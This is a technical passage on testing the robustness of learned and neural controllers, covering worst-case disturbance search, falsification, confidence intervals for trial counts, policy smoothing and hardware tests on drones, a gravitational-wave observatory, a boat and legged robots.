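| γ | Attacker's best push | Payoff from x = 1 |
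|---|---|---|
| Very large | almost none | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.03x | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.09x | 1.42 |
| 2.1 | 0.31x | 1.68 |
| Below 2 | no limit | no limit |

As γ approaches 2, the best push approaches 0.5x, which is just enough to stop x from shrinking. Solving the game therefore gives the long, steady push that random tests miss.

With the actuator limit, a large enough push drives x away permanently, so the payoff is unbounded for every γ unless the tester also limits the size of the pushes.

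Ogunmolu and colleagues tested a neural network that controlled a simulated robot arm inserting a peg into a slot. They trained a separate attacker for each of several values of γ. When γ fell below 1.5, the policy's performance collapsed and the arm no longer reached its target. Their formula multiplies the disturbance energy by γ instead of γ², so 1.5 corresponds to a gain of about 1.2 in the simulator's units of distance per unit of torque. Each attacker may find only a locally best attack, and a stronger one could cause the collapse at a higher γ. As they note, the method can overstate the policy's robustness but not understate it.

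### Falsifying a written requirement

Falsification is a search for an input that makes the system break a written requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses requirements written in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about signals over time. Each run has a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. For the requirement that a car's speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, the value is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. A run that peaks at 119.6 scores about 0.4, and one that peaks at 120.2 scores about −0.2. The search tries to minimize this value.

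Suppose the one-variable example must keep x within 2 of zero for 50 steps. Its robustness value is then 2 minus the largest |x| over those steps. This value falls steadily to 0.6 as a constant force rises to 0.7. A search can follow the decline toward larger forces, but it can't predict from the decline the sharp drop just beyond 0.7.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared several search tools on standard benchmark problems. Three of the requirements concern a neural network that makes a levitating magnet follow a target, and one concerns a recurrent neural network that controls a steam condenser. FReaK fits a linear model to simulated runs and calculates which input should come closest to breaking the requirement. The third method asks a language model to propose inputs, given the requirement, the names of the signals and the results so far. The table shows how many of 10 searches found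 a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulations those searches needed.

| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, NN | 10 (39) | 10 (2) | 1 (97) |
| Magnet, NNβ | 0 | 10 (31) | 0 |
| Magnet, NNx | 0 | 10 (192) | 10 (1) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45) | 0 |

Random sampling easily found a violation of the first requirement but none for the other three, even with up to 1,500 simulations per search. The language model had only 100 simulations per search, which may explain some of its failures. It ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the study's 21 requirements.

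The language model also failed in every search to break two requirements about when a car's gearbox changes gear. Gear numbers are whole numbers, so the robustness value stays flat over wide ranges of inputs and gives the search no direction. Random sampling, with its larger budget, broke one requirement in one of its 10 searches and the other in three, after more than 900 simulations on average.

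*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) applies a different method to the magnet. It fits equations to the system's behaviour, then uses optimal control to calculate an input that breaks the requirement in those equations. Because the equations may be wrong, the input counts as a violation only if it also breaks the requirement on the original simulator.

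### What a failed search means

A single violation disproves the claim that a loop always meets its requirement, at least for the simulator that produced it, but a search that finds no violation may have missed one. For example, a tester who used only random sampling on the magnet would have passed the network on NNβ, even though FReaK found a violation in all 10 of its searches.

Small changes to a search can determine whether it finds a failure. When Shi and colleagues set the attacker's reward to the negative of the robot's reward, the attacker no longer made the robot fall. The robot's reward mostly measures how well it walks. A fallen robot receives zero, while one that walks badly receives a negative reward, so the attacker could do better by making the robot walk badly than by making it fall.

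Retraining against the failures a search has found can leave others in place. Shi and colleagues retrained a policy against an attacker that could push sideways in only one direction, and a new attacker that could push either way toppled it with pushes from the other side. After they retrained the competition-winning policy, a new attacker could not topple it even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. They acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

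Failing to find a damaging perturbation proves that none exists only if the search is exhaustive, as when branch and bound covers every state and disturbance in a region. For some models, a formula gives the worst disturbance without a search. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, use such a formula in the controller itself. At each state, they calculate which commands would move the system closer to rest even under the worst disturbance allowed, and they replace the network's command with the nearest of these. In their simulations, policies from ordinary reinforcement learning often became unstable under disturbances, while those with the correction stayed stable.

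### Are the worst cases realistic?

A common objection to worst-case search is that it finds perturbations that would never occur. Shi and colleagues agree that testing a 50-kilogram robot with a force of 10,000 newtons would teach nothing, so they took the limits from field experience. Their first attackers also jumped back and forth between the extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do. To prevent this, the researchers allowed each perturbation to change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds and penalised attackers whose outputs changed abruptly.

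They then compared the attack with the robot's actual orientation errors, which peaked at almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground, and concluded that the risk of such a failure in use is "non-negligible". The comparison supports the size of the attack's errors, but it does not show how often real errors follow the damaging pattern.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the shape of the set of allowed perturbations also affects how realistic a worst case is. If the set lets friction take a new value at every time step, the worst case may be a floor that turns slippery exactly when each foot lands.

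Another approach is to search for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. Adaptive stress testing does this by training an attacker that is rewarded both for causing failure and for using probable disturbances. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a well-known application in which Lee and colleagues searched for the most likely flight paths that end in a mid-air collision between aircraft equipped with a prototype collision avoidance system.

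In the one-variable example, suppose the force at each step is an independent Gaussian random number. Sequences of forces with a smaller sum of squares are then more likely.

| Forces that carry x to 5 or beyond | Sum of squares |
|---|---|
| One push of 5 | 25 |
| 0.8 for 16 steps | 10.2 |
| Pushes that grow to 1.4 over a few steps, then slowly fade | 6.9 |

The last sequence is the most likely way for this loop to fail. If the forces have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 700 times as likely as the steady push. This ranking depends on the assumed probabilities, because real wind often blows the same way for many steps, which makes a steady push much more likely than it would be if the force at each step were independent.

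### The largest tolerable sensor error

A tester who does not know how large the sensor errors will be can turn the question round and ask how large they can get before performance becomes unacceptable. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, answer this for systems with a finite number of states and sensor readings. Their observation model Z gives the probability of each reading in each state. In a changed model Z′, each probability may differ from the original by up to δ. They look for

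the largest δ for which V(Z) − V(Z′) ≤ Δ for every allowed Z′

where V is the policy's expected total reward and Δ is the loss that the tester accepts. A larger δ allows every model that a smaller one allows, and more, so the worst loss can never shrink as δ grows. Binary search is therefore always reliable here, unlike in delay tests, and the algorithm calculates the worst loss at each δ it tries.

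In the fixed version, the error probabilities depend only on the state and the action, as with a badly calibrated sensor, while in the history-dependent version they can also depend on what has happened so far. Kraske and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rover that must decide whether to cross a patch of sand. Large, smooth grains and small, angular grains are safe, while the other combinations of size and texture trap the rover. The rover measures size first, then texture.

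Suppose the grains are large and angular. The rover then drives into the sand if it misreads either their size or their texture, but not both. A history-dependent error probability can make a texture error more likely after a correct size reading and less likely after a wrong one, which a fixed probability cannot do. For an accepted loss of 10 per cent, the largest tolerable δ was 0.108 with the fixed probability and 0.101 with the history-dependent one.

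The history-dependent limit is never higher than the fixed one, so it is a safe substitute, and it is easier to calculate. The history-dependent algorithm solved a problem with 1.5 million combined states in about 31 minutes, while the fixed one ran out of memory on a benchmark with only 14 states.

In the one-variable example, the two limits are equal because the worst error is constant. If x has to stay within 2 of zero, the loop tolerates sensor errors up to 1.43 in both versions.

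The tolerable deviation depends heavily on the task and the policy. For an accepted loss of 5 per cent, it was 0.003 in a benchmark where an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, and 0.14 in one where a rover samples rocks. Another test compared two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one designed for a measuring machine that is 99 per cent accurate and the other for a machine that is about 90 per cent accurate. Each policy accepted about 1 in 100 faulty parts on its own machine, but the one designed for the less accurate machine tolerated much larger measurement errors.

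This method covers every allowed deviation, unlike the attacks on walking robots, so its result is a guarantee for the model, up to a small numerical error. The guarantee does not cover errors in the model of how the system moves. It also assumes that sensor readings with zero probability in the original model stay impossible, but a broken sensor may produce them.

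## How many random trials a stability claim needs

A worst-case search tries to find any allowed perturbation that makes the loop fail. Random trials estimate how often the loop fails when the perturbations come from a stated source, such as gusts drawn at random from a given range. The tester needs no model of the plant. However, the trials must be independent, and the estimate applies only to conditions drawn the same way.

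### The interval around a success rate

Suppose a robot stays upright in 18 of 20 randomly perturbed runs. Its observed success rate is 90 per cent, but a robot with a true rate of 75 per cent would do at least as well in about 9 per cent of such tests. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Many robotics papers now use the Wilson interval. With k successes in n trials, p̂ = k/n, and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are

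( p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 successes in 20 trials, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the true success rate is (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or about 70 to 97 per cent. If many testers calculated such intervals from their own data, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives an interval of zero width when every trial succeeds. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports Wilson intervals of 72 to 100 per cent for 10 successes in 10 trials and 0 to 28 per cent for 0 in 10.

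Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, calculated how many trials it takes to reach a given precision when the true rate is near 50 per cent, where the interval is widest:

| Interval extends at most | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points each way | 21 |
| 15 points | 39 |
| 10 points | 93 |
| 5 points | 381 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many trials. The simulated benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) runs 10 episodes per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points each way, so it compares policies by their totals over all tasks. For claims about a single task, it recommends at least 100 episodes.

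### Runs without a failure

If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A tester who sees 300 runs without a failure can therefore state, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. For any large n, the corresponding limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n.

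| Runs, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2 per cent on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, while the table implies 86.1 per cent. The 83.2 figure comes from a two-sided interval, which splits the 5 per cent risk of error between its two ends.

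These bounds apply only to random perturbations. The four-legged robot that never fell in 1,000 trials with standard pushes has a failure rate of at most 0.3 per cent under those pushes, but a trained attacker toppled it every time.

The number of random trials needed does not depend on how many quantities the tester perturbs. A guaranteed bound on the gain of an unknown nonlinear loop, by contrast, needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of perturbed quantities. In random testing, 300 successful runs support the 1 per cent bound on failure probability whether the tester varied one parameter or a thousand. In exchange, the tester accepts that some perturbations may cause failure and does not learn which ones.

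### Stability as a probability over starting states

The one-variable example returns to rest from any starting state within 5 of zero. It therefore returns to rest with probability 5/6 if x starts at a uniformly random point between −6 and 6, and always if x starts between −4 and 4.

Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, used random starting states to show that an accurate network can still be unstable. They trained networks to imitate the optimal controller for a simulated unstable system with 64 state variables. They tested whether each network could bring the system to rest from the same 100 starting states, at the edge of the region covered by the training data, and considered it unreliable if it failed even once. Some networks that matched the optimal commands very closely on unseen data failed this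 test.

Two other designs passed every run, even with low-accuracy networks. One adds the network's output to a conventional linear controller, and the other adds it to the linear formula from which such a controller derives its commands. Both subtract the network's output at the target, which guarantees that the target is a resting point. Passing all 100 runs puts an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the failure rate for starting states drawn this way.

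Stability depends on the network's largest error, so average accuracy is a poor guide to it. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues prove that the state stays near the target if the largest difference between the network's command and the optimal one is small enough. A tester can only estimate that difference from samples, and random samples easily miss the region where the error is largest when there are many state variables. If that region is half as wide as the test range in every direction, it fills half of the range with one state variable, about a thousandth with ten, and less than 10⁻¹⁹ with 64. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues therefore prefer to search for the largest error by optimisation.

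### When test conditions differ from use

Suppose a tester runs the one-variable example 300 times, each time with a constant force drawn at random between 0 and 0.7. All the runs succeed, because the loop withstands any constant force up to 0.714. But if the forces in use are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, about 11 per cent of them drive x away permanently, far more than the 1 per cent bound.

The bound from the test can also limit the failure rate in use if the test covers every condition that occurs in use. If no condition is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most five times the rate in the test, or 5 per cent here. No such factor exists for forces above 0.7, because the test never included them.

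Dependence between trials causes a similar error. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. In an extreme case, 300 runs take place in 10 sessions, and the machine's state that day decides every outcome in a session. The tester then has only 10 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

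### Telling two controllers apart

Comparing two controllers takes more trials than measuring one, because both success rates are uncertain. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing true success rates of 60 and 70 per cent takes about 356 trials per controller. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent risk of reporting one that does not exist. Abuelsamen calculates that distinguishing 50 from 70 per cent takes 93 trials per controller.

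Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference. If one controller succeeds in 60 of 100 trials and another in 75 of 100, their Wilson intervals are 50 to 69 per cent and 66 to 82 per cent. These overlap, but a standard test finds the difference significant, because a gap this large would arise about 2 per cent of the time if the controllers were equally reliable.

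Giving both controllers the same random seeds, and so the same starting states and perturbations, makes a comparison more sensitive. A run that both controllers pass, or both fail, then says nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the seeds on which they disagree and asks whether one controller wins more of them than a fair coin would allow. Suppose controller A passes 70 of 100 shared seeds and controller B passes 60:

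- If A passes every seed that B passes and 10 more, all 10 disagreements favour A. A fair coin would be this one-sided about 2 times in 1,000.
- If A alone passes 28 seeds and B alone passes 18, a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five.

The number of pairs needed therefore depends on how often the controllers disagree. Abuelsamen calculates that distinguishing rates of 50 and 70 per cent takes 57 pairs if the controllers disagree on 30 per cent of the seeds, and 96 if they disagree on 50 per cent, the rate expected when pairing has no effect. Each pair takes two runs, so the first case needs 114 runs, compared with 186 without pairing.

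The same calculation applies when comparing one controller with and without a perturbation. Suppose a perturbation lowers the success rate from 50 to 30 per cent, and the tester runs 40 unpaired trials in each condition. The ratio of the two rates is 0.6, but Abuelsamen gives its interval as 0.34 to 1.06, which includes 1, the value for no loss. Detecting the loss reliably takes 101 trials per condition.

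Testing many pairs raises the risk of a false finding. If two controllers are equally good on 16 tasks, and each task's test has a 5 per cent risk of error, the chance of at least one false difference can reach 56 per cent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each test needs stronger evidence.

### Stopping a comparison early

If a tester finds no significant difference after 50 trials, running 50 more and repeating an ordinary test gives an invalid result, because each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. Five evenly spaced looks raise a 5 per cent risk of a false positive to about 14 per cent. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) explain this problem and present a test for pass-or-fail results that allows a look after every trial. Their test needed up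 to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. The test keeps a running number X, which starts at 1. After each trial of both controllers,

X becomes X × (1 + ξ × (new controller's score − old controller's score))

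where ξ is between 0 and 1 and is fixed before the trial. If the new controller is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new controller better as soon as X reaches 20. With pass-or-fail scores and ξ = 0.5, this takes eight trials that only the new controller passes, provided there are none that only the old one passes.

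Partial-credit scores carry more information than pass-or-fail results, so a test that uses them can need fewer trials. On five tasks with a real robot and a limit of 500 runs, the pass-or-fail test used 376 runs and the partial-credit test used 286, although neither reached a decision on every task. A robot can complete more steps and still fail just as often, so a higher progress score is not evidence of a higher success rate. The statistical guarantee assumes that trials are independent and conditions don't change.

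### A guarantee from added noise

The methods so far say nothing about an adversary. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get a worst-case bound from random trials by changing the controller. The procedure is called policy smoothing:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every observation, both in training and in use.
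2. Run many episodes with this noise and measure the success probability p.
3. For any perturbation of the observations whose energy norm over the whole episode is at most B, the success probability is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random number falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.95 and B = σ, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645, and Φ(0.645) is about 0.74.

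| Success with noise only, p | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The formula comes from the least robust task, which succeeds exactly when a single noise value stays below a threshold. If the task succeeds with probability p, the threshold is σΦ⁻¹(p). When an attacker raises the noise value by B, the task succeeds only if the original noise is below σΦ⁻¹(p) − B, which happens with the probability given by the formula. Kumar and colleagues prove that no other task or attack has a lower success probability for the same p and B, even if the attacker sees everything that has happened and adapts. The proof treats the plant and the network as black boxes.

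A tester can only estimate p from trials, so they have to calculate the guarantee from the lower confidence bound on p. With 9,500 successes in 10,000 episodes, the guarantee at B = σ is 0.73. With 19 successes in 20 episodes, the success rate is the same, but the lower bound is 0.78 and the guarantee falls to 0.42.

The theorem's bound can be very loose because it does not depend on the plant. Suppose the one-variable example must keep x within 2 of zero for 50 steps, and the tester adds noise with σ = 0.4. The noise gives x a standard deviation of 0.32, so x practically never reaches 2 and 10,000 runs will all succeed. This puts p at 0.9997 or higher, which guarantees 95 per cent success up to B = 0.71. A constant sensor offset spreads that budget over all 50 steps, so the guarantee covers an offset of up to 0.71/√50, or 0.1. With the same noise, the loop actually tolerates an offset of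 about 0.7 at 95 per cent success.

The budget covers the whole episode, so an episode 100 times as long reduces the guaranteed offset tenfold. In the video game Pong, for example, Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for a single round of about 100 steps, but these did not scale to a full game. A larger σ raises the tolerable B but gives the controller worse information, which lowers p. The guarantee does not cover forces, delays or changes in the plant.

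In two short tasks, one-round Pong and balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed performance of the smoothed policy was higher than the measured performance of an ordinary policy under attack. Attacks on the smoothed policies did much less damage than the guarantee allows, and Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attacks were weak.

For tasks scored by total reward rather than success or failure, one approach estimates the probability of exceeding each reward level, reduces each probability with the formula and adds up the results. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses optimisation to calculate a lower bound on the average total reward directly.

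### What researchers report

Many robot studies run too few trials to support their comparisons. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that ran experiments on a real robot, 19 never state the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 trials.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) tested general-purpose manipulation policies, running each one 50 times per task and condition on real robots and 200 times in simulation. The operators ran the policies in random order without knowing which was running, and used a camera overlay to restore the same starting scene for each. Many of the effects were detectable only with these larger samples, and the team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". Even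 50 runs leave an uncertainty of about 13 percentage points in either direction when the success rate is near 50 per cent.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends stating the test conditions, using several measures besides success rate, analysing the results statistically and describing how the robot fails. Publishing the raw counts also lets readers check a comparison. *HWAM* (2026) reports 84 successes in 119 trials for its own humanoid policy and 75 in 120 for the model π0.5. The difference is 8 percentage points, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about −4 to 20, so these trials do not show which policy is better.

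The intervals in *HWAM* account for randomness in the trials but not in training. Training the same network again with a different seed could produce a controller with a different success rate, so a claim about a training method needs several trained controllers. Intervals for results pooled over many tasks can similarly leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The main intervals in *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, leave it out, but an additional interval for its core set of 50 tasks includes it by also resampling the tasks at random.

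Researchers can also fix their analysis before they see the data. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) compares learned controllers with heavily tuned PID controllers. PID controllers are the standard type in industry and respond to the error, its running total and its rate of change. The researchers fixed the protocol before the test data existed, and their main goal was to lower the cost by at least 5 per cent when training started from generic settings. The paper reports that the learned controllers missed this goal in all three families of simulated plants. When training started from the tuned PID settings, the cost fell by 1.9 to 3.5 per cent, and the improvement remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

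## Tests on real hardware

Thousands of simulated trials can give a precise failure rate, but only for the simulator. A physical trial includes the real machine's unmodeled dynamics, delays in its electronics, and noise that doesn't fit a simple distribution, whether or not the tester knows about them. Physical trials also cost more, because a failed run can break the machine, and many laboratories can afford only a few runs per condition.

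### Oscillations that appeared only in flight

In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a network in simulation to control the roll and pitch of a 3.8-kilogram fixed-wing drone. The first flights produced oscillations that had not appeared in simulation, so strong that the researchers had to halve the network's commands to keep the drone in the air.

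They first suspected that the simulator damped the pitching motion too much, but cutting that damping to a tenth helped only somewhat. They then looked at the delay between a command and its effect, which they had estimated at 10 milliseconds for the real system and set to the same value in the simulator. When they trained a controller with this delay and then raised the delay in simulation, oscillations like those in flight appeared. Training a controller with a delay of 100 milliseconds almost eliminated the oscillations in flight.

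The evidence that delay caused the oscillations is indirect. Bøhn and colleagues believe that 100 milliseconds is far longer than the drone's real delay. Training for a long delay also increases the loop's phase margin, which protects against other modelling errors, so the remedy could have worked even if delay was only part of the problem.

The flights revealed two more errors. The drone rolled more slowly to the left than to the right, because the network had learned to compensate for a simulated propeller that twisted the airframe more strongly than the real one did. The drone also settled at a constant offset from its target angles, which it had not done in simulation. Several changes to the training reduced this offset, but none removed it.

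The simulator's model came mainly from wind-tunnel measurements and airflow calculations. To check it, the researchers added a fast oscillating signal to the wing-flap commands for 15 seconds in flight. The measured forces and moments still differed clearly from the model's predictions, most of all in pitch.

### A neural controller at a gravitational-wave observatory

The LIGO Livingston Observatory in Louisiana detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors 4 kilometres apart. The laser light presses on the hanging mirrors and makes one of their tilting motions unstable, so a feedback loop must hold them steady. Between 10 and 30 hertz, the tilt sensor's signal is almost entirely noise. The controller passes some of this noise on to the mirrors, where it can hide gravitational waves. In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory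 using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) trained a network to lower the gain from sensor noise to mirror motion in this band while still rejecting slow disturbances such as ground motion.

Failure is expensive here. If the mirrors move too far, the laser light falls out of resonance, and restoring it takes 30 to 90 minutes. The researchers therefore tried their method on a smaller prototype at Caltech first. Before each network ran at the observatory, they also tested it in simulation on altered plants and with added disturbances:

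| What changes | Range in training | Range in the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the seismic noise | 1 to 5 times the base level | 1 to 10 times |
| Frequency of the unstable tilt | ±20% | ±20% |
| Frequencies of other resonances | fixed | ±20% |
| Sudden steps and impulses | none | up to 100 counts |
| Short bursts of waves, 3 to 30 hertz | none | up to 100 counts |
| Extra delay | none | up to 50 control steps |

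Counts are the digital units of the observatory's control system. The article's supplement lists these ranges but not the pass criteria or the point at which each network failed. The longest delay is about 0.2 seconds, almost half a cycle of the unstable tilt, so the checks probably went past the point of failure.

On 5 December 2024, a network had sole control of this tilt for more than 10 minutes. Networks had already controlled it in April and August, and the total time comes to well over an hour. The longest run, in August, used an earlier network with a much smaller effect:

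| | December network | Usual controller, same day | August network | Usual controller, same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of data | 750 s | 350 s | 3,300 s | 560 s |
| Control signal, 10 to 30 hertz | 0.025 counts | 0.79 counts | 0.16 counts | 0.68 counts |
| Tilt error | 33 counts | 11.3 counts | 33.5 counts | 11.3 counts |

The December network cut control noise in the band about 32-fold, and up to 100-fold in parts of it, while the August network cut it about fourfold. Both let the mirrors tilt about three times as far as the usual controller did. The researchers estimate that 33 counts is about 80 nanoradians, and the design limit is 250 nanoradians, so the observatory did not need the accuracy that the network gave up.

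The successful runs tested the networks against normal seismic activity, not against the bursts and shifted resonances of the simulated checks. They were also far shorter than the time an observatory has to run. If failures came at random at a constant rate, 55 minutes without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one every 18 minutes.

The average noise level also does not show how the noise varies over time. Searches for gravitational waves work best when the statistics of the background noise stay constant. Above about 5 hertz, the statistics of the network's control signal varied more over time than those of the usual controller's signal. Buchli and colleagues consider the effect weak at present but expect it might matter if the detector becomes more sensitive, and they list reducing it as a goal for later networks.

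Other controllers also looked good in simulation. Buchli and colleagues used convex optimisation to design linear controllers, with constraints that included a disk margin of at least 0.5 and stability when the unstable tilt's frequency shifts. In its balanced version, that disk margin guarantees a phase margin of about 28 degrees, while the observatory's usual controller has 15 to 20. The optimised controllers had similar predicted performance to the networks, but the researchers judged them unfit for the observatory for two reasons:

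- The controllers are unstable on their own, so their output would grow without limit if the loop opened.
- They react very aggressively to disturbances. In a simulated burst close to the frequency of the unstable tilt, an optimised controller responded with large commands, while the network reacted mildly because a function in its last layer limits its output.

Unlike the network that replaced them, the rejected controllers had a guaranteed margin for the model. The decision to replace them was based on a simulated perturbation test that the margin did not cover.

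### The same 14 conditions in simulation and on the water

Applying the same perturbations to the simulated and the real machine is a more direct check of a simulator. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) did this in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* with a 1.35-metre boat that collects floating waste between its two hulls. A small network trained in simulation steers the boat by setting the power of two thrusters. To make the trials repeatable, a program supplied target positions in the form the boat's camera would have reported them.

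The boat headed for the same 15 targets, 3 to 9 metres away, under each of 14 conditions, for a total of 210 trials in a simulator and 210 matching trials in the field. A trial succeeded if the boat passed within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach. Energy is the total thruster effort per metre of distance to the target, in arbitrary units.

| Condition | Success, simulated | Success, field | Energy, simulated | Energy, field |
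|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 100% | 100% | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Position estimate 100 ms late | 100% | 100% | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| Target position shifted by up to 50 pixels | 100% | 100% | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Load of 5.2 kg, 10 cm off centre | 100% | 100% | 35.6 | 41.0 |
| Right thruster at half command | 100% | 93% | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Moderate combination | 100% | 100% | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Strong combination | 100% | 100% | 57.1 | 54.9 |
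| Policy trained without the thrusters' rate limit | 93% | 73% | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| The same policy, position estimate 100 ms late | 67% | 60% | 60.4 | 64.0 |

The simulator predicted well which conditions would be hard. The rank correlation between energy use in simulation and in the field is 0.95 across all 14 conditions, and the same four conditions used the most energy in both. The gap in energy was largest for the moderate combination, where the real boat used 18 per cent more than the simulated one. That combination includes the load, and Batista and colleagues attribute the extra energy used with loads to drag and shifts in the centre of mass that the simulator did not capture.

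The published gaps between simulation and field make the agreement look slightly better than it was. The article defines the gap as the average absolute difference between matched trials, but the values it reports equal the differences between the simulation and field averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

The worst results came from a limit on how fast the boat's thruster commands can change, which the researchers discovered only by measuring it. A proprietary microcontroller imposes the limit, and going from full reverse to full forward takes up to 2 seconds. To test its effect, Batista and colleagues trained a second policy without the limit, then ran it on the boat and in a simulator that had the limit. In both, the boat swung from side to side and used almost twice as much energy. The policy reached 14 of 15 targets in simulation and 11 of 15 in the field, a difference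 that could easily be chance.

A simulator that included the rate limit predicted the problem, but one without it would not have. Large errors in the target's position, which are easier to imagine and simulate, had little effect.

### Pushes, loads and wind

Tests from 2025 and 2026 on legged robots and drones are less systematic. Pushes are the hardest to compare because testers often don't know how strong the pushes are.

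*Booster Lab* (2026) reports that a humanoid stayed upright when struck by a 10-kilogram ball released from a height of 1.3 metres. The estimated impulse, which is force multiplied by time, was up to about 50 newton-seconds. That equals the ball's momentum after such a fall, so the robot received less if the ball kept moving forward after the impact.

*ADP* (2026) reports that a simulated humanoid stayed up in at least 80 per cent of trials with impulses of up to 115.5 newton-seconds. It also shows the real robot recovering from repeated pushes, but does not measure them. Because its threshold is a simulated success rate, comparing it with a single impact estimated on another humanoid's hardware does not show which robot is sturdier.

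*Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026) compares two planners without measuring the pushes directly. A person pushed the robot 10 times per experiment while it alternated between the planners, which also protects the comparison against slow changes such as a warming motor. The researchers used the growth rate of the robot's balance error at the moment of the push as a stand-in for push strength, and this rate differed by less than 5 per cent between the planners. The new planner cut the average recovery time by 57 per cent when the robot had several surfaces to lean on.

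A test with many pushes can still cover some directions poorly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports more than 300 pushes to a two-legged robot from all directions, grouped into 45-degree sectors. The robot withstood pushes to its back and sides better than pushes from the front. One corner seemed unusually robust, which the paper attributes to too little data there.

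Machines can make impacts more uniform. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) uses a test in which a 500-gram steel ball swings like a pendulum from a fixed height into a standing four-legged robot. The feet start in the same place in every trial, but the controller lets the body settle in slightly different poses, so the ball hits a different spot each time.

Loads are easier to compare because a tester can weigh them:

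- With 8 kilograms on its back, a legged robot with the baseline policy failed in *PACE* (2026), while a version that also estimates and compensates for disturbances still walked with 11.5 kilograms.
- On a beam 15 centimetres wide, two policies that had both done well in simulation carried at most 6 and 9 kilograms on one side of a four-legged robot, according to *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026).
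- A humanoid handled objects successfully in all 20 trials when they were empty or weighed 0.5 kilograms, and in 18 of 20 at 1 and 2 kilograms, in *FORGE* (2026). With 20 trials each, the data don't show that the heavier loads made any difference.

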